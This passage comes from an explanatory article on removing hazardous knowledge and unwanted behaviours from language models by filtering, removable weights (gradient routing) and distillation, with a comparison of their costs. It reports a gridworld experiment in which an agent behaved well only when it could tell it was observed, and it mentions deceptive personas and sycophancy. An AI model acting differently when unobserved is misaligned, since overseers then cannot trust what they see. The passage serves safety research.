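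UNDO worked less well on hazardous knowledge. Applied to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, it slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and computer security material but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.9 points on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute UNDO's weaker result to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

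### Cost, precision and timing

| Route | Compute | Labels needed | To remove something new later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Under 1% extra, but a full run for each version | All the training text | Retrain |
| Removable weights | 5% to 6% extra for SGTM; one run for all GRAM versions | Part of the training text | Retrain, unless the target already has its own part |
| Distillation | Up to the cost of retraining, after the original training | A small forget set | Unlearn and distil again |

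Filtering is the simplest choice for a developer who wants to publish the weights of a single model and can identify the dangerous text in advance. Removable weights make more sense when different users need different abilities, or when the labels are incomplete. Only distillation can deal with a target that nobody thought of before training. It is too expensive to repeat for every deletion request. However, companies already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and unlearning just before that step would add little cost.

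The routes also differ in how finely they can separate the target from everything else. O'Brien and colleagues' filter drops whole documents, including any harmless material in them, while gradient routing can work on single words. But no route avoids the overlap between harmful and legitimate knowledge. If a model can infer how to make a pathogen more dangerous from ordinary biology, removing the specialised papers will not be enough, and removing the ordinary biology would ruin the model for legitimate use.

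Behaviours are harder for all of these methods. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text were sometimes less resistant to certain attacks than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a few documents, but fails for tendencies that don't require it. The persona account of emergent misalignment also suggests that behaviours are hard to filter out. If a model learns deceptive characters from stories about villains, a filter would have to remove a large part of fiction, and the model might then fail to recognise deception in others.

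Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to control a behaviour in a small grid world, where an agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost. They wanted it to choose the diamond, but they could observe its choice only some of the time, and the agent could tell when it was observed. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided ghosts when observed and walked to nearby ones when not. With gradient routing, the observed choices trained two modules, one for each destination, and the researchers then ran only the diamond module. With 5% of the squares observable, gradient routing did about as well as other methods with six times as much observation.

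Sycophancy has no such clean division, so a module trained on flattering answers would probably absorb useful abilities too. Distillation may be the better option, because the developer needs only a teacher that already behaves well and does not have to identify the text or weights that caused the fault. The published experiments removed a language, arithmetic skills and hazardous knowledge, so it is still unknown whether a disposition would also fail to transfer to the student.
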